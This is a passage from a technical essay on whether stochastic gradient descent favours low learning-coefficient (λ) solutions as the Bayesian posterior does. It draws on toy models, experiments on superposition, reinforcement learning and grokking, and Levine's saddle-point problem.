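The noise in SGD comes from the random choice of training examples, so its strength varies with position and direction. Even a small variation can outweigh the effect of λ. Suppose T is 0.05 on the w = −1 side of the hill and 0.06 on the other side. The long-run odds then change from 5 to 1 in favor of w = 1 to about 2.3 to 1 in favor of w = −1, because the weights leave the noisier side more easily. With temperatures of 0.01 and 0.012, the odds in favor of w = −1 are about 18,000 to 1.

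In the regression example, SGD's noise can't carry w over the hill if the steps are small enough, however long training lasts. Each data point's gradient is a multiple of the derivative of g, which is zero at the top of the hill. A model with one parameter is an extreme case, since a large network has many ways around a hill.

A network with output abx shows what happens when SGD can move along the minima. Suppose the function to learn is zero, so both axes consist of solutions. A step on one example (x, y) subtracts ηrb from a and ηra from b, where r = (abx − y)x. This gives exactly

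new a² − new b² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²)

If the recorded outputs are pure noise with variance 1 and x² averages 1, r² still averages about 1 once the network has learned the function. With η = 0.01, the difference a² − b² halves about every 7,000 steps. Since ab also stays near zero, both weights shrink and the network approaches the crossing. The posterior favours the crossing too, but only by a factor of log n. λ is 1/2 everywhere on both axes, so the pull toward the crossing doesn't come from a difference in λ.

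If every recorded output is exactly zero instead, r shrinks to zero as the network fits the examples, and the movement stops. With small steps, a network that starts at a = 1 and b = 0.5 ends near a = 0.87 and b = 0. So SGD's preference can be much stronger than the posterior's or almost absent, depending on whether the network can fit every example.

Larsson also describes a 2022 theorem by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues that covers more general noise. They assume that the minima form a smooth surface and that the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it. SGD then drifts towards parts of the surface where the loss curves less. λ is the same everywhere on such a surface, so this preference corresponds to the constant in the volume law and not to the λ log n term.

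### Experiments with SGD and a posterior

*Patterning* cites Mingard and colleagues' *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021) as evidence for a link between SGD and the Bayesian posterior. They compared how often SGD finds each function with its probability under an approximate posterior, and found a strong correlation. But a function's frequency includes every set of weights that computes it, so the comparison can't show how often SGD finds each of the different mechanisms for the same function.

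*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* compares particular solutions of a small network. The network receives six numbers, only one of them nonzero, compresses them to two and is trained to reconstruct all six. Each input has a direction in the plane, and at many parameter settings where the gradient is zero, these directions form a regular polygon. A pentagon leaves out one input, though in one variant a small positive bias gives a constant output for it.

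| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with positive bias | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The researchers sampled from the posterior on ten datasets at each sample size. The posterior's weight moved from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 samples, close to the 600 that the free energy formula predicts. They also ran SGD 400 times on 1,000 samples, and the loss plateaued at values matching the same family of solutions.

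SGD's moves between solutions didn't always match the posterior's. The researchers did not observe SGD going from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior prefers the hexagon at 1,000 samples. SGD did go from the pentagon to its variant with the positive bias. That variant has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss, so the leading terms of the free energy favor the hexagon at every sample size. The researchers say that SGD and Bayesian transitions need not be related, and that distance or a high barrier between two solutions could explain a missing SGD transition. These results are evidence against exact agreement between SGD and the posterior, but they don't test the preference at equal loss because the solutions have different losses.

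#### A drift at nearly constant regret

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* reports a result closer to equal loss. The researchers trained networks to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. Here regret, the shortfall from the best possible expected reward, takes the place of the loss. The cheese was often in the top-left corner, and training typically passed through three policies:

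- move up or left at random;
- head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way;
- go straight to the cheese.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* gives average λ estimates of 28, 126 and 329 for these policies across 25 networks. The estimates rose as regret fell, as in the Bayesian trade-off between fit and complexity, but this doesn't show what SGD does when regret is equal.

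During the third policy, however, the estimate of λ gradually fell in every run while the policy and its regret hardly changed. The paper attributes this to SGD finding simpler representations of the policy. A preference for small λ would predict such a fall, but the mechanism may not have changed. As with classifiers, training can keep pushing the probabilities of the right actions closer to 1, which makes regret less sensitive to small changes in the weights and can lower the estimate. Comparing the networks' internals before and after the fall would help to separate these explanations. The paper calls the exact relationship between its posterior and SGD an open challenge.

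#### Grokking

Grokking is a weaker test because the memorising and general solutions have equal loss only on the training sample. It still raises the question of how long SGD takes to move between solutions.

Lakkapragada hypothesises that the time from memorising to grokking depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the two. The hypothesis is based on Arrhenius's law from chemistry, in which the waiting time for a reaction depends exponentially on the height of an energy barrier. But the difference in free energy between the start and the end doesn't determine the height of the barrier between them. Lakkapragada lists estimating the free-energy barrier as future work.

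Lakkapragada counts the negative slope of the weak relation as agreement, but the printed formula implies a positive slope if the effective inverse temperature is positive. The second test, on 60 superposition-type networks, was inconclusive, and the sign of the slope depended on the method for detecting transitions. Neither result gives much support to a law that predicts when SGD will change solutions.

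Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, use λ only to rank the solutions and leave the timing to the dynamics of training. They study networks that add numbers modulo p and whose hidden units square their inputs. For typical solutions in which K hidden units are active, they derive

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

up to a maximum set by the number of quadratic functions the network could represent. Each unit has 3p weights, and one of these degrees of freedom is redundant because rescaling the incoming weights can cancel a change in the outgoing ones. The formula gives the same λ to all typical solutions with the same number of active units, so it can't separate mechanisms among them.

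Cullen and colleagues also report that estimates of λ during training track the onset of generalisation. This supports using λ to monitor a change of solution, but it doesn't show that the difference in λ caused the change. A new solution could have a different λ regardless of why SGD moved to it.

### Levine's "Opposing staircases" problem

Levine proposes starting with deep linear networks, where researchers can solve the training dynamics exactly in some cases. When such a network starts with small weights, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and then the weaker ones. The training loss stays nearly constant before each drop. On each plateau, the weights are near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions.

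The name "Opposing staircases" refers to the idea that a measure of complexity rises as the loss falls. λ can't be that measure as currently defined, because the definition requires a local minimum. At a saddle, many nearby parameters have lower loss, so the volume of parameters that are at most ε worse doesn't shrink to zero with ε. Levine asks mathematicians to find the right replacement, compute it at each saddle, and prove or disprove that it rises as the loss falls.

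Levine suggests one candidate, the exponent for the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. In the smallest case, this exponent falls from the saddle to the minimum, when it should rise. Suppose a network has output abx, the function to learn is sx with s positive, and the loss is (s − ab)²/2. Near the saddle at a = b = 0, the loss differs from the saddle's by about s·ab. The area where this difference is below ε is proportional to ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the minimum, where ab = s, the exponent is 1/2.

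The candidate has a problem in larger networks too. If the loss rises in some directions from a saddle and falls in others, it equals the saddle's loss on a surface with one dimension fewer than the parameter space. The region where the loss is within ε of the saddle's therefore has a volume of at least a constant times ε, so the exponent can't exceed 1 at any saddle and can't keep increasing as the network learns more patterns.

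A better invariant could explain the order in which a deep linear network learns patterns, but it would not by itself explain how gradient descent chooses between mechanisms of equal loss, because the loss falls from one saddle to the next.

### What the λ log n prediction would require

A test requires two mechanisms in one architecture that provably give the same outputs on all the data, have known values of λ, and can both be reached by SGD. The no-input and no-output networks meet the conditions on outputs and λ, but they only compute zero, so researchers would need a pair that solves a real task.

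Researchers could start some training runs at each of the two mechanisms. If SGD approximately samples from a posterior-like distribution, both groups of runs should end with the same proportions of the two mechanisms. If the proportions still depend on where the runs started after the usual length of training, the long-run distribution doesn't determine the outcome.

Matching proportions wouldn't be enough, because they also depend on curvature and the number of symmetric copies. The effect specific to λ is how the odds change with the noise. If the noise is the same in every direction and the multiplicities are equal, the log odds should be linear in log(1/T), with a slope equal to the gap in λ. Reducing T by a factor of 100 should then multiply the odds by 10 for a gap of 1/2, but by 10¹⁰ for a gap of 5, which no feasible number of training runs could measure. Small gaps are therefore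 better for this test, even though large ones matter more in practice.

For SGD, someone would have to show that its uneven noise leads to the same law, or find the law that replaces it. They would also have to explain how the number of samples enters. In the noisy-descent argument, the λ log n term appears only if T is proportional to 1/n. But with a fixed learning rate and batch size, adding more data from the same source doesn't shrink SGD's noise in this way. So even if SGD favours small λ, the strength of that preference might depend on the training settings instead of growing with log n.
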